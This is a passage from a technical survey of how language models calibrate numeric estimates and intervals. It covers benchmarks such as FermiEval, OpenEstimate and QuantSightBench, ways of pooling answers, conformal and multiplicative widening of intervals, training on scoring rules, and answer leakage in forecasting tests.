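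A plausible cause of overconfident intervals is that both bounds depend on figures the model has already written in its working. Each run could then be too confident while different runs disagree. This dependence would not explain an error that recurs in every run, such as always recalling the figure for cement when the model needs the one for concrete.

### Rounding and faulty keys

FermiEval's answer key gives only whole powers of ten, and this rounding usually raises coverage. Suppose a model's interval is 400 to 20,000 before rounding, and the true answer is 15,000. Rounded to the nearest power of ten, the bounds become 10³ and 10⁴ and the truth becomes 10⁴, so the interval still contains it. Rounding all three numbers by the same rule can't reverse their order, so it never pushes a truth out of the interval, but it can bring one in. For example, a truth of 28,000 is above the original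 upper bound, but it also rounds to 10⁴ and would count as a hit.

Rounding lowers coverage only if the model rounds differently from the answer key. In an unfavourable case, where the model always rounds its lower bound up and its upper bound down, the coverage of calibrated 99% intervals would fall to about 97–99%, and that of 90% intervals to about 85–89%, for a model with a typical error between a factor of 3 and a factor of 10. The loss is small because the key's rounding roughly offsets the effect of the model's.

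Rounding is a bigger problem when a model names a single power of ten. Under the prompt's instructions, it should do this if nearly all the probability is there. For example, a model whose estimate is 3,000 might answer 10³. If the true value is 3,300, the correct answer rounds to 10⁴, and the model misses even though its estimate was only 9% off. A calibrated model would name both powers here.

Faulty answer keys are a more serious possibility. If a third of the keys were so wrong that no sensible interval could contain them, a perfectly calibrated model's 99% intervals would contain only about 66% of the keys, close to what the models achieved. Its 90% intervals would contain about 60%, so its coverage would also look fairly flat.

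Another result suggests that far fewer than a third of the keys are wildly wrong. Epstein and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini answer with only an exponent, and recorded the probability it assigned to each one. Intervals built from these probabilities covered 85%, 89% and 90% of the answers at the three levels. If a third of the keys had been wildly wrong, the intervals could hardly have covered 90% of them without being extremely wide. Perhaps a tenth of the keys are that bad, which would explain about ten of the 34 missing points at the 99% level. Most of the overconfidence therefore appears to be real, at least for these small models.

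### OpenEstimate

Renda and colleagues built their test, OpenEstimate, from records instead of puzzle answers, so its answer key should be more reliable. The records came from an American health survey, the PitchBook database of company funding and job listings on Glassdoor. To produce a question, they chose up to three conditions at random, kept the records that met them and computed an average, such as the mean weight of American adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level in a given range. They discarded groups with too few records and required each added condition to shift the average by at least 5%.

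Of the 178 statistics, 159 have at least one condition. A model's training data probably includes the average weight of American adults, but few sources are likely to give the average for this combination of diabetes and mercury. A model can still make a good estimate if it has learned how weight varies with diabetes.

The models answered with a probability distribution, choosing a bell curve, a lognormal or a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and so suits percentages. With the mean of each distribution as the estimate, most models' average errors were no smaller than those of estimates based on five randomly drawn records, and some were much larger.

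A model's distribution can also serve as a prior to combine with data. Suppose a model estimates patients' average weight at 90 kg with a standard deviation of 4 kg, and a sample of five patients averages 82 kg with a standard error of 9 kg. Bayes' rule weights each figure by one over the square of its uncertainty, so the combined estimate is 88.7 kg, much nearer to the model's figure because its standard deviation is smaller. If that standard deviation is too small, the combined estimate gives the model's figure too much weight.

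The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than the records alone, first by itself and then combined with the same records.

| Subject | 5 records: model alone | 5 records: combined | 30 records: model alone | 30 records: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 37% | 71% | 9% | 71% |
| Company finance | 51% | 70% | 51% | 82% |
| Health | 74% | 70% | 38% | 50% |

With five records, the combination won about 70% of the time in every subject. With thirty, it made no difference for health, where the data were now good enough on their own. In company finance, the model's general knowledge still helped, probably because a few companies raise enormous sums and a sample of thirty often contains none of them, which makes its average too low. These percentages count wins of any size, so a combination that wins 71% of the time may improve the estimate only slightly.

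The models were overconfident on company finance and underconfident on pay. On finance, even for the best models, an interval had to extend three standard deviations on each side of the mean to include 80% of the true values. A calibrated bell curve needs only 1.3, so the stated spread was too small by a factor of about 2.3. Greater stated uncertainty went with larger errors on health, but not reliably on finance or pay.

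All the models also tended to overestimate, since more than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of their distributions. Changing the temperature, the amount of reasoning or the general instructions had no important effect in tests on o4-mini and GPT-4o.

### Why the two results differ

FermiEval shows severe overconfidence, while OpenEstimate's results are mixed. One reason is that they ask about different kinds of quantities. An average adult weight is almost certainly between 50 and 150 kg, so even a poorly informed model can give a range that contains it. The number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania has no such familiar limits. Company funding, which also varies enormously, is the part of OpenEstimate most like a Fermi problem, and the models were clearly overconfident there.

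The tests also measure different parts of the distribution. A 99% interval depends entirely on the tails, where Alpert and Raiffa's students did worst. Renda and colleagues mostly scored the whole distribution or checked which quarter of it contained the true value. A model could do reasonably well on those measures and still give very bad 99% intervals.

Finally, OpenEstimate included reasoning models, which could work through a question at length, and its prompt included repeated instructions to express uncertainty about the average, not the variation between individuals. A model that confused the two would give a distribution that was much too wide. This confusion may have contributed to the underconfidence about pay, despite the instructions.

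### Newer models

A test from April 2026 gave much worse results on similar questions. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 95% intervals on 400 statistics about personality, health and pay. Renda and colleagues also used two of the four datasets, the health survey and the job listings. Coverage ranged from 9% to 44%.

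Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning made the intervals wider on average but did not significantly improve coverage. Hobor and colleagues write that the intervals would need to be two to five times as wide to reach 95% coverage. Their formula actually gives a factor of four to ten, because it measures the adjustment on each side of the estimate in units of the interval's full width. That is less than the typical factor of 17 for Yaniv and Foster's participants, although the questions were very different.

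The wording may have made the models look worse than they are. In one question, models had to give the percentage of Germans who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" and a "95% confidence interval". In a survey report, a confidence interval usually describes only sampling error. For a share of 20% among 500 people, it extends 3.5 percentage points either way. A model that imitated such reports would give an interval far too narrow to express its own uncertainty about the share. The question also doesn't define "extremely high", so part of each error may come from guessing the definition.

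Not all the errors were in the same direction as in OpenEstimate. On the health survey, the models' median answer for a percentage was 18%, while the true median was 40%. A user therefore can't correct for overestimation by lowering every estimate.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, set the width of the range instead of asking models to choose it. Each question gave a person's sex and an age they had already reached. The model guessed the person's age at death and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the actual probability, so the stated one can be checked directly.

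On average, the models gave a 34% probability that a guess was within one year of the correct answer, but only 10% of guesses were. For 20 years, they gave 81%, and 92% of guesses were within that range. They were overconfident about narrow ranges and underconfident about wide ones because their confidence changed less than the difficulty did. People show the same pattern.

The five reasoning models were much better calibrated than the other six. Their average confidence was 53.5% and the actual probability was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the others. The correlation between stated and actual probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest. Although these reasoning models from 2025 were well calibrated on this task, newer ones failed badly on Hobor and colleagues' intervals.

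Judging a range may be easier for models than producing one, as it is for people. But the tasks also involve different kinds of uncertainty. People die at different ages, and a model can learn from public tables how much those ages vary. For a fixed number, such as a share of the German population, the model has no such table to learn from and must judge the limits of its own knowledge. A fair comparison would have the same model both produce and judge ranges on the same questions.

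Newer models may do better than these, but *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that newer ones were not always better calibrated. Two of the models did better than the one person who took the test.

### Ways of asking a model

Most tests ask a model directly for two bounds, as Qin and Andriushchenko do for forecasts. Renda and colleagues compared three ways of asking for a distribution: its parameters, five percentiles, or a mean and a standard deviation. The format made no important difference to accuracy or calibration.

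Percentiles are probably still the safest of the three, because they are harder to get disastrously wrong. To describe a lognormal with a median of $30 by its parameters, a model has to write the natural logarithm of 30, which is about 3.4. If it writes 30 instead, the median becomes about $10 trillion. The prompt had to include a warning about this mistake. Percentiles are in ordinary units, so a person can quickly see whether they make sense.

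None of these studies asked a model to write down probabilities for a set of bins, the method that worked best in Haran and colleagues' experiments. Reading GPT-4o-mini's probabilities for each exponent is similar, because it divides 100% among a list of possible answers. This raised coverage at the 90% level from 63% to 85%, but it also removed the written reasoning, so the bins may not explain all of the improvement. Few users can see these probabilities, but anyone can ask a model to write down its probabilities for a set of bins. For a Fermi problem, each bin could be a factor of ten, with open-ended bins at the top and bottom so that the list doesn't hint at the answer.

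A model could also easily be asked to judge an interval in a new conversation. The first run's interval for the world's concrete was 2.5 to 7 billion tonnes a year, and a second run could be asked only how likely that interval is to contain the true figure. A low probability would be a reason to widen the interval, but a high one would be less informative because the second run might also recall the figure for cement instead of concrete.

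## Pooling answers and correcting intervals

A user can try to improve a model's estimate by asking the same question many times and combining the answers. If the model's intervals are too narrow, the user can widen them by an amount learned from past questions, or a developer can train the model to give better ones.

### Thirty answers from one model

Chuang and colleagues tested repeated sampling on three sets of questions. The 15 marble-type questions ask how many marbles, M&Ms or quarters fill a container such as a shot glass. Another 15 ask for a future figure, such as Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2024, and supply the figure from about a year earlier. The last 51 ask what share of the vote Kamala Harris would win in each US state and Washington, D.C., given the results since 1976.

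Each model answered every question 30 times. The table shows the average normalized error on the marble questions for four ways of getting one number from a model. The single answer is the model's answer at temperature 0.

| | Median | Most frequent | Mean | Single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.49 | 1.40 | 4,556 | 29.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
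| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1,588 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.6 | 1,155 | 10,005 | 1,593 |

The mean does badly because one absurd answer can dominate it. When asked how many marbles fill a one-cup measure, Mixtral-8x7B gave 30 different answers between 0 and 73,384. The largest came from a run that put the cup's volume at 3,844 cubic inches instead of about 14. The median was 81, close to the correct answer of 62. Taking the most frequent answer doesn't help when no answer repeats, and it can also select a refusal. Mistral-7B answered 0 to the Tesla question in nine of 30 runs, sometimes because it treated the question as unanswerable.

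Most of the improvement in the table comes from discarding outliers, which the normalized error exaggerates. The answer of 73,384 has a normalized error of about 1,180 but a log error of only 3.1. GPT-4 rarely gave such extreme answers, so the median of its 30 answers was barely more accurate than a single answer.

The human figure comes from 230 students. Chuang and colleagues used only answers from people who knew both the object and the container well, which left about 65 answers per question. It is not clear that the two best models beat this crowd, because their scores of 0.49 have standard errors of about 0.12, and picking the best two of ten models tends to inflate their scores.

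On the questions about future figures, the median scored between 0.08 and 0.10 for seven of the nine models. Repeating the earlier figure supplied in the question would have been about as accurate, scoring 0.085.

Taking the median didn't remove a large error in Harris's favour on the election questions. Llama-2-7B's median estimates gave Donald Trump 194 electoral votes, but he won 312. The other three methods gave him between 148 and 191, so the median was the most accurate of the four. In a smaller test on the 2025 German election, the models did worse and the median helped less consistently.

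### Errors that every answer shares

People can also average their own guesses. Vul and Pashler showed in 2008 that the average of a person's two guesses tends to be more accurate than either guess, especially if some time passes between them. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, had people base their second guess on a different premise. According to the British Psychological Society, this made the average 4.1% more accurate than the first guess, compared with 0.3% for people who just guessed twice.

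These gains are small because a person's two guesses share most of their error, and the same is true of a model's answers. Let *b* be a model's average log error on a question and *s* the typical variation of its answers around that average. If *N* answers vary independently, the typical error of their average on the logarithmic scale is

√(*b*² + *s*²/*N*)

Averaging more answers reduces the error from variation among them, but not the error they share. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured both for ten small open models on RealFP, the set of Fermi problems by Kalyan and colleagues. The shared error was about 2.0 orders of magnitude and the variation about 0.75. These figures give a typical error of 2.14 orders of magnitude for one answer and 2.00 for the average of thirty, a 6% improvement that would barely grow with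 thousands more answers.

Fortuna and Bertalanič's follow-up paper, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), found even less benefit from averaging. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by 1.7% for the median model. If each answer had been just as far from the truth, but too high or too low at random, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1 made the answers about four times as spread out but changed the error of a ten-answer average by at most about 1%.

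Sampling may help reasoning models more than either paper suggests. Some of their prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning, which gives repeated runs less chance to reach different answers through different reasoning. On Chuang and colleagues' marble questions, averaging helped gpt-oss-20b most, and that model reasons before answering regardless of the prompt. Its error fell by 21.7%, compared with 2.1% for the median model. On RealFP, though, no model in the later paper gained more than 6%. Neither paper tested a leading model, but averaging would not correct an error that a model makes in every run, such as recalling the figure for cement instead of concrete.

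When an answer key is wrong, every correct answer misses it in the same direction, which also looks like shared error. The earlier paper therefore set aside 144 of the 529 questions, where the models' median estimate was more than three orders of magnitude from the key. On the remaining questions, averaging thirty answers still reduced the error by only about 10%. The filter is crude because it also removes questions that all the models got badly wrong. An audit for the later paper flagged only 5.5% of the keys as probable errors.

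All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at around two million. This tendency is hard to correct because a user sees only the estimate and can't tell whether the true value is larger or smaller. When Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a correction to questions with known answers, it pulled the estimates even closer together instead of spreading them out, but it helped a little by removing the models' overall bias. On new questions, pooling thirty answers improved on a single uncorrected answer by 4.3% with the correction and 1.5% without it.

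### Answers from several models

Averaging answers from different models can cancel some of their errors. If *M* models are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have correlation *r*, the error of their average is √((1 + (*M* − 1) × *r*)/*M*) times that of one model. Both papers found correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 after limiting the influence of extreme questions. At 0.6, averaging five models reduces the error by 18%, and adding more models can't bring the reduction above 23%.

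The measured benefit depends on which models are mixed. In the earlier paper, combining one answer from each of five models of similar size gave an average error of 1.45, compared with 1.80 for a single answer from the best of them. In the later paper, a mixture of five similarly accurate models was 6.6% better than their own averages, but not significantly better than repeated answers from the best of the five. None of 4,928 mixtures significantly beat repeated answers from the most accurate model in the study. The models' accuracy mattered far more than how much their errors differed, so adding a weak model for variety is usually a mistake.

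Stronger models also share errors, at least on yes-or-no forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an outcome that surprises one good forecaster will surprise the others. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the forecasting company Mantic reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave such similar forecasts that combining them helped little, while Grok 4 added more.

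When copies of a model discuss their answers, the answers move closer together but don't become much more accurate, so agreement after a discussion is not a reason for confidence. In the later paper by Fortuna and Bertalanič, two rounds of discussion among five copies cut the spread of their answers by 93%, while the average error fell only from 2.25 to 2.23. Copies that revised their answers alone improved at least as much.

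### Averaging distributions or averaging quantiles

Combining intervals requires another choice. Suppose one model gives a 90% interval of 300 to 3,000 and another gives 30,000 to 300,000, and both distributions are lognormal.

One can average the quantiles, the values below which a given share of the probability lies. On a logarithmic scale, the 5th percentiles, 300 and 30,000, average to 3,000 and the 95th percentiles average to 30,000, so the combined interval runs from 3,000 to 30,000. It is as narrow as the original intervals and covers exactly the range to which both models assigned low probability.

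The alternative is to average the distributions, giving each possible value the average of the two models' probabilities for it. The result has two humps and a 90% interval from about 390 to 230,000. It is much less precise, but it shows that the models disagree.

On the logarithmic scale, the variance of an averaged distribution equals the average variance of its members plus the variance of their means, so disagreement between members always widens it. If each member is already calibrated, the combined interval will tend to be too wide. Averaging quantiles instead gives an interval whose width is the average of the members' widths, so it suits members that are well calibrated and roughly agree.

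Language models usually give intervals that are too narrow, so averaging their distributions is the safer default. Averaging can't help when the models share an error, because combining forecasts with the same wrong centre keeps that centre and adds no width.

For the same reason, the spread of repeated answers makes a poor interval. If the shared error and the variation between answers are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 0.75 orders of magnitude, the middle 90% of a model's answers would contain the truth only about 46% of the time. Estimating a model's typical error requires comparing its answers with known values.

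### Conformal adjustment

Conformal adjustment uses a model's past misses to widen its future intervals. Epstein and colleagues applied it to their 1,000 Science Olympiad problems, half of which served as past questions. For 90% intervals on a logarithmic scale, it works like this:

1. Ask the model for intervals on past questions whose answers are known.
2. For each question, measure how far the truth lies outside the interval. If the truth is inside, record the distance to the nearer bound as a negative number.
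3. Sort these misses from smallest to largest. With *n* questions, pick the one whose position is 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. Move both ends of every new interval outward by that amount.

With 99 past questions, this picks the 90th smallest miss. If that miss is 1.5 powers of ten, we divide the lower bound of each new interval by about 32 and multiply the upper bound by the same factor. An interval of 1,000 to 100,000 becomes roughly 32 to 3.2 million. If the 90th miss were negative, the intervals would shrink.

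This works because, if the new question is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its miss is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest old miss. This holds even if the misses don't follow a bell curve, and whatever the reason for the model's overconfidence. With only 99 past questions, the corrected coverage will typically be off by about three percentage points.

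The adjustment brought all three models that Epstein and colleagues tested close to the nominal coverage. It also lowered the interval score (lower is better) by an average of 25% at the 90% level, 28% at the 95% level and 59% at the 99% level. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's scores, and the last column is for a method that uses token probabilities.

| Nominal level | As stated | After conformal adjustment | From token probabilities |
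|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.9 | 20.8 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 55.6 | 42.7 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 237.6 | 109.0 | 191.0 |

A score of 109 is still terrible. If the scores are in powers of ten, as the formula suggests, an interval from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁵⁰ would do better as long as it always contained the answer. The adjusted 99% intervals have the right coverage but may be almost useless. With 500 past questions, the fifth-largest miss determines how much the 99% intervals are widened, so five absurd answers or faulty answer keys are enough to make every interval far too wide. The 90% adjustment is much less sensitive to such errors because it depends on the 50th-largest miss.

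The adjustment's main assumption is that new questions resemble the old ones, which statisticians call exchangeability. Epstein and colleagues' test satisfied it because both halves came from the same collection. The assumption may not hold if someone learns the adjustment from school competition problems and then asks about a company's sales. A new version of the model may also need a new adjustment. If the model has memorized the old answers, its errors on them will be too small, and so will the adjustment.

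Even when the assumption holds, the 90% coverage is only an average over all questions. Coverage could be 100% on easy questions and 80% on hard ones. The method makes this more likely because it widens every interval by the same amount, including those that were already wide enough. In the example above, an interval spanning one power of ten would grow to four, and one spanning six would grow to nine.

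### A simple widening rule

A user with only a coverage figure can multiply the width of each interval instead of adding a fixed amount. If errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale and the intervals are centred correctly on average, the factor is

widening factor = *z*(nominal level) / *z*(coverage)

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations an interval must extend on each side of the centre of a bell curve to contain a given share of it. It is 1.64 for 90% and 1.15 for 75%, so 90% intervals that contain the truth only 75% of the time should be about 1.4 times as wide.

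| Coverage of 90% intervals | Widen by |
|---|---|
| 85% | 1.1 times |
| 80% | 1.3 times |
| 75% | 1.4 times |
| 65% | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 2.4 times |

For an interval of 500 to 5,000, the midpoint on the logarithmic scale is about 1,580, and each bound is a factor of 3.16 away. Raising that factor to the power of 1.43 gives 5.2, so the new interval runs from about 300 to 8,200.

The rule is only as accurate as the coverage figure it uses. If the 75% coverage was measured on 100 questions, the long-run figure could easily be anywhere from 66% to 84%, and the right factor anywhere from about 1.2 to 1.7.

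The rule's assumption that errors follow a bell curve is a bigger weakness, because real errors often include a few very large ones. Yaniv and Foster's participants gave 95% intervals that contained the truth 43% of the time. The rule would widen these intervals by a factor of 3.5, but reaching 95% coverage would have required a factor of about 17. Yaniv and Foster worked in raw units instead of logarithms, which may account for some of the gap. The rule is reasonable for a modest shortfall, such as 75% coverage instead of 90%, but not for a large one.

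With 99 past questions, one can correct intervals without assuming a bell curve. Conformal adjustment by multiplication calculates how many times wider each past interval would have to be to just reach the truth, then multiplies the width of new intervals by the 90th smallest of these factors. Unlike the version that Epstein and colleagues used, it widens an uncertain answer more than a confident one. But it can't widen an interval whose two bounds are equal, and FermiEval's prompt allowed such intervals.

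### Using the model's own probabilities

When there are no past questions to learn from, the intervals can only come from the model itself. Epstein and colleagues built intervals from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini gave to each exponent. They took the 20 most likely first tokens and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 100%. They then selected exponents, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passed the nominal level. The interval ran from the smallest selected exponent to the largest.

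At the 90% level, the resulting coverage of 85% was much better than that of the stated intervals, but the interval score was worse (see the table above) because the added width outweighed the gain in coverage. One cause may be that the method includes the gaps between the exponents it selects. If it selects 3, 4 and 12, the interval covers everything from 3 to 12. The method also requires token probabilities, which the other two companies did not provide in enough detail.

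Piskorz and colleagues also trained their small networks to predict percentiles of a model's answers, which saves the computation needed for sampling. Because these percentiles describe the model's answers and not the true value, they preserve any error the answers share.

If Epstein and colleagues' perception-tunnel account is right, another option is to ask for an interval many times and keep the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. If the slice in each run contains 65% of the probability, 20 runs would be enough for a good 90% interval, because these two bounds should on average fall at about the 5th and 95th percentiles.

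Fortuna and Bertalanič's results cast doubt on whether this would work. In small models, answers to the same question varied much less from run to run than they differed from the truth. A model that behaves this way will give similar bounds every time, so the interval between the outermost ones will still be too narrow. Running each of 100 old questions 20 times could test this directly.

### Training on a scoring rule

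Developers can also train a model to give better distributions in the first place. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on how close each answer is to the truth, the model learns to repeat one best guess, and the spread of its answers can no longer show how uncertain it is.

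Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, scored the whole set of answers instead. They used the CRPS, which penalizes a forecast distribution for its distance from the outcome, and rewarded each answer by how much it improved the set's score. Suppose the truth is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8. The CRPS of the set is 0.89. Removing either the 4 or the 8 raises it to 1.25, while removing the 3 raises it only to 1.00. The 8 gets the same reward as the 4, although it is three times as far from the truth, because it is the only answer above the truth.

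Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to predict how fast a program runs, how much memory it uses and three properties of molecules. They then compared the coverage of its 90% intervals with the coverage of intervals from models trained in other ways.

| Training method | Average distance from 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| Imitating correct answers | 15 points |
| Reward for each answer's closeness | 42 points |
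| Reward for the whole set (CRPS) | 3 points |

The new method also reduced the prediction error. All three results include a later adjustment of the spread, similar to the simple widening rule, which wasn't enough for the models trained by the other two methods. But these are narrow tasks with many examples (6,000 for each of the two programming tasks), and Park and colleagues did not test Fermi problems.

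Other researchers train models to output quantiles directly. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (2025) reports calibration errors of 0.04 to 0.07 for a model trained on product prices. In *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026), Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues trained models to output 99 quantiles of an Airbnb listing's price, giving them eight similar listings and their prices as context. A new way of producing the quantiles more than halved the width of one model's 90% intervals, but the model's score for the whole distribution stayed the same, so the narrower intervals are not evidence that its forecasts were better overall.

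Zhu and colleagues also show that the wrong training target can pull a model's outer quantiles too close to the middle. Each listing had several observed prices. If a developer trains every quantile against only the median of those prices, the model learns the range in which the median is likely to lie, which is much narrower than the range of the prices themselves.

Published work on forecasting world events mostly covers yes-or-no questions. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several scoring rules as rewards, and all of them improved calibration on 965 new questions. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?", after which it matched the best general models of the time. The model had to give a full distribution over when the event would happen, and a program used that distribution to calculate the probability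 for the date in question. Mantic wrote in March 2026 that it was already training models on numeric questions too.

A proper scoring rule can stop being proper when used as a training reward. GRPO, a popular training method, compares several answers to the same question and usually divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation. *AlphaBet* (2026) explains that this division can distort the probabilities a model learns to report.

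Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model's answers are all close to 10%. When the event happens, the usual squared-error reward pushes the answers up nine times as hard as it pushes them down when the event doesn't happen. Since the event happens one time in ten, the pushes balance and the model stays at 10%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every push equally strong, so the nine pushes down outweigh the one push up, and the model drifts towards 0%. Mantic did not divide by the standard deviation.

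It is still unclear whether training is better than correcting intervals afterwards. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call for comparisons that give both approaches the same data, model and computing budget. Correction has a practical advantage for Fermi problems because a hundred questions with reliable answers are enough to adjust 90% intervals, while training would probably take thousands. RealFP has only 928 problems, and some of its reference answers are badly wrong.

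## Forecasting quantities that do not exist yet

The main test of language models' intervals for future quantities is QuantSightBench, which Qin and Andriushchenko published in April 2026.

### QuantSightBench

Qin and Andriushchenko produced the benchmark's 1,000 numeric questions by adapting an automated process from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025). One language model reads a news article and writes questions that the article answers. A second rejects unclear questions and rewrites any that give the answer away. Chandak and colleagues used the process for questions with short verbal answers, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. Qin and Andriushchenko also tried to remove questions that a model could answer by calculation or from memory. About a quarter of the benchmark's questions are about business, finance and technology,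 and nearly a fifth are about politics.

Eleven models answered each question when given the question alone, with background, and with a news search that returned up to five articles at a time. The models were prompted to judge whether each article was relevant and then give a lower bound, a median and an upper bound. The table shows some of the results with search.

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
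|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

All eleven models were overconfident. By the simple widening rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals would need to be about 1.3 times as wide to reach 90% coverage, and DeepSeek's about 1.9 times. Models with public weights, such as GLM and DeepSeek, did worse than the leading closed ones.

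The interval scores were also poor, with GPT-5.4 averaging 7.32 on the logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, a forecaster could get the same score with intervals that always contained the true value but had an upper bound 1,500 times the lower one.

A few unit mistakes could account for much of this. Suppose a question asks for an answer in millions, the correct answer is 3, and a model gives a narrow interval around 3,000,000. The interval misses by about 13.8 in natural log units, and the penalty is 20 times that, or 276. Ten such mistakes in 1,000 questions would add 2.8 points to the average score but lower coverage by only one percentage point.

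### Search, reasoning effort and the stated level

Search helped GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 most. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that weaker models mainly lack information, while stronger models already get much of what they need from the background passage.

For two of the stronger models, coverage was lower with search. GPT-5.1's intervals contained 76% to 78% of the answers with background alone, depending on how much the model reasoned, and 74.6% with search. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 70% to 73% and 68.0%. These differences are small enough to be partly chance. A model that finds a recent figure may also narrow its interval too much around it.

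Coverage fell from about 86% on questions where models did one round of searching to 65% on questions where they did five. Qin and Andriushchenko think this is because models search more when a question is hard, not because searching harms the forecast. If so, users can treat a long series of searches as a warning sign before the outcome is known.

The next table shows coverage at three levels of reasoning effort, with background but no search.

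| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% |

Only Opus 4.5's gain is clearly too large to be due to chance. Even at high effort, its coverage was below GPT-5.1's at low effort, so the choice of model mattered more than the amount of reasoning.

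Stating the 90% level in the prompt also affected the results. When the prompt asked for an interval without giving a level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and its interval score worsened from 7.32 to 11.44. Opus 4.6's coverage fell from 73.6% to 67.0%. These drops are not evidence of greater overconfidence, because an interval with no stated level has no target coverage, but they show why users should always specify a level.

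Qin and Andriushchenko also asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. The models widened their intervals as the confidence level rose, which GPT-4o-mini did not do on the Fermi problems. But they did not widen them enough, so coverage fell furthest below the stated level at 95%.

### Answers that were already public

A forecasting test should ask only about quantities that nobody knows yet. Qin and Andriushchenko print three sample questions from the benchmark, which is supposed to cover September 2025 to January 2026. The answers to all three were public before September 2025.

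| Question | Answer in the key | Public since |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly climate finance for developing countries by 2035, $ billion | 300 | 24 November 2024 |
| Confirmed deaths in the Air India crash by October 2025 | 260 | 12 July 2025 or earlier |
| Silver market's supply deficit in 2025, million ounces | 117.6 | 16 April 2025, as a projection |

The climate figure comes from an agreement that nearly 200 countries reached in Baku, according to UN Climate Change's *COP29 UN Climate Conference Agrees to Triple Finance to Developing Countries* (2024). The death toll was in the news a month after the crash, for instance in Fortune's *Fuel to Air India jet engines was cut off moments before crash* (2025). The toll could still have changed by October, but repeating the known figure was an obvious forecast.

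The silver question has a different problem because its answer is itself a forecast. The 117.6-million-ounce deficit is an April projection from the Silver Institute's *Green Economy and Artificial Intelligence Contributed to the Record High* (2025). Informist's *Silver Institute says market to remain in deficit for fifth consecutive year* (2025) reported that the institute had lowered its estimate to 95 million by November. The mining news article *Silver faces sixth year of deficit with stock drawdown raising squeeze risks* later put the 2025 deficit at 40.3 million. A model that answered "30 to 100" would have been right about the silver market but marked wrong, while one that found the April projection and answered "110 to 125" would have been marked correct.

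The three printed examples are not a random sample, so they don't show how many of the 1,000 questions have this problem. It is probably common, though, because the questions were written from news articles, which often repeat old figures. Chandak and colleagues warn about this. For their own test set, they used a model with web search to find the earliest date on which each question had an answer, and kept only the 64% of questions whose dates fell within the test period. Qin and Andriushchenko describe no such check.

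Suppose 36% of their questions also had answers that were public early, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained 95% of those answers. Its coverage on the true forecasts would then be about 70% instead of 79%. Outdated answer keys, like the one for silver, would lower the measured coverage by counting some good forecasts as misses. It would help to find when each answer first appeared and report coverage separately for questions that were still open.

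### Leakage in tests on past events

In a backtest, researchers test a model on past events so they don't have to wait for outcomes. The result is valid only if the model has no information from after the supposed forecast date.

Testing on events after a model's training cutoff keeps the outcomes out of its training data only if the cutoff date is right. When Chandak and colleagues asked Qwen3 models for their cutoff, they gave different dates, most often October 2023 and June 2024. Chandak and colleagues tested on events after April 2025, when the developer released the models, because the released models couldn't have been trained on later events. Qin and Andriushchenko relied on documented cutoffs before September 2025, although several of their models came out after that date.

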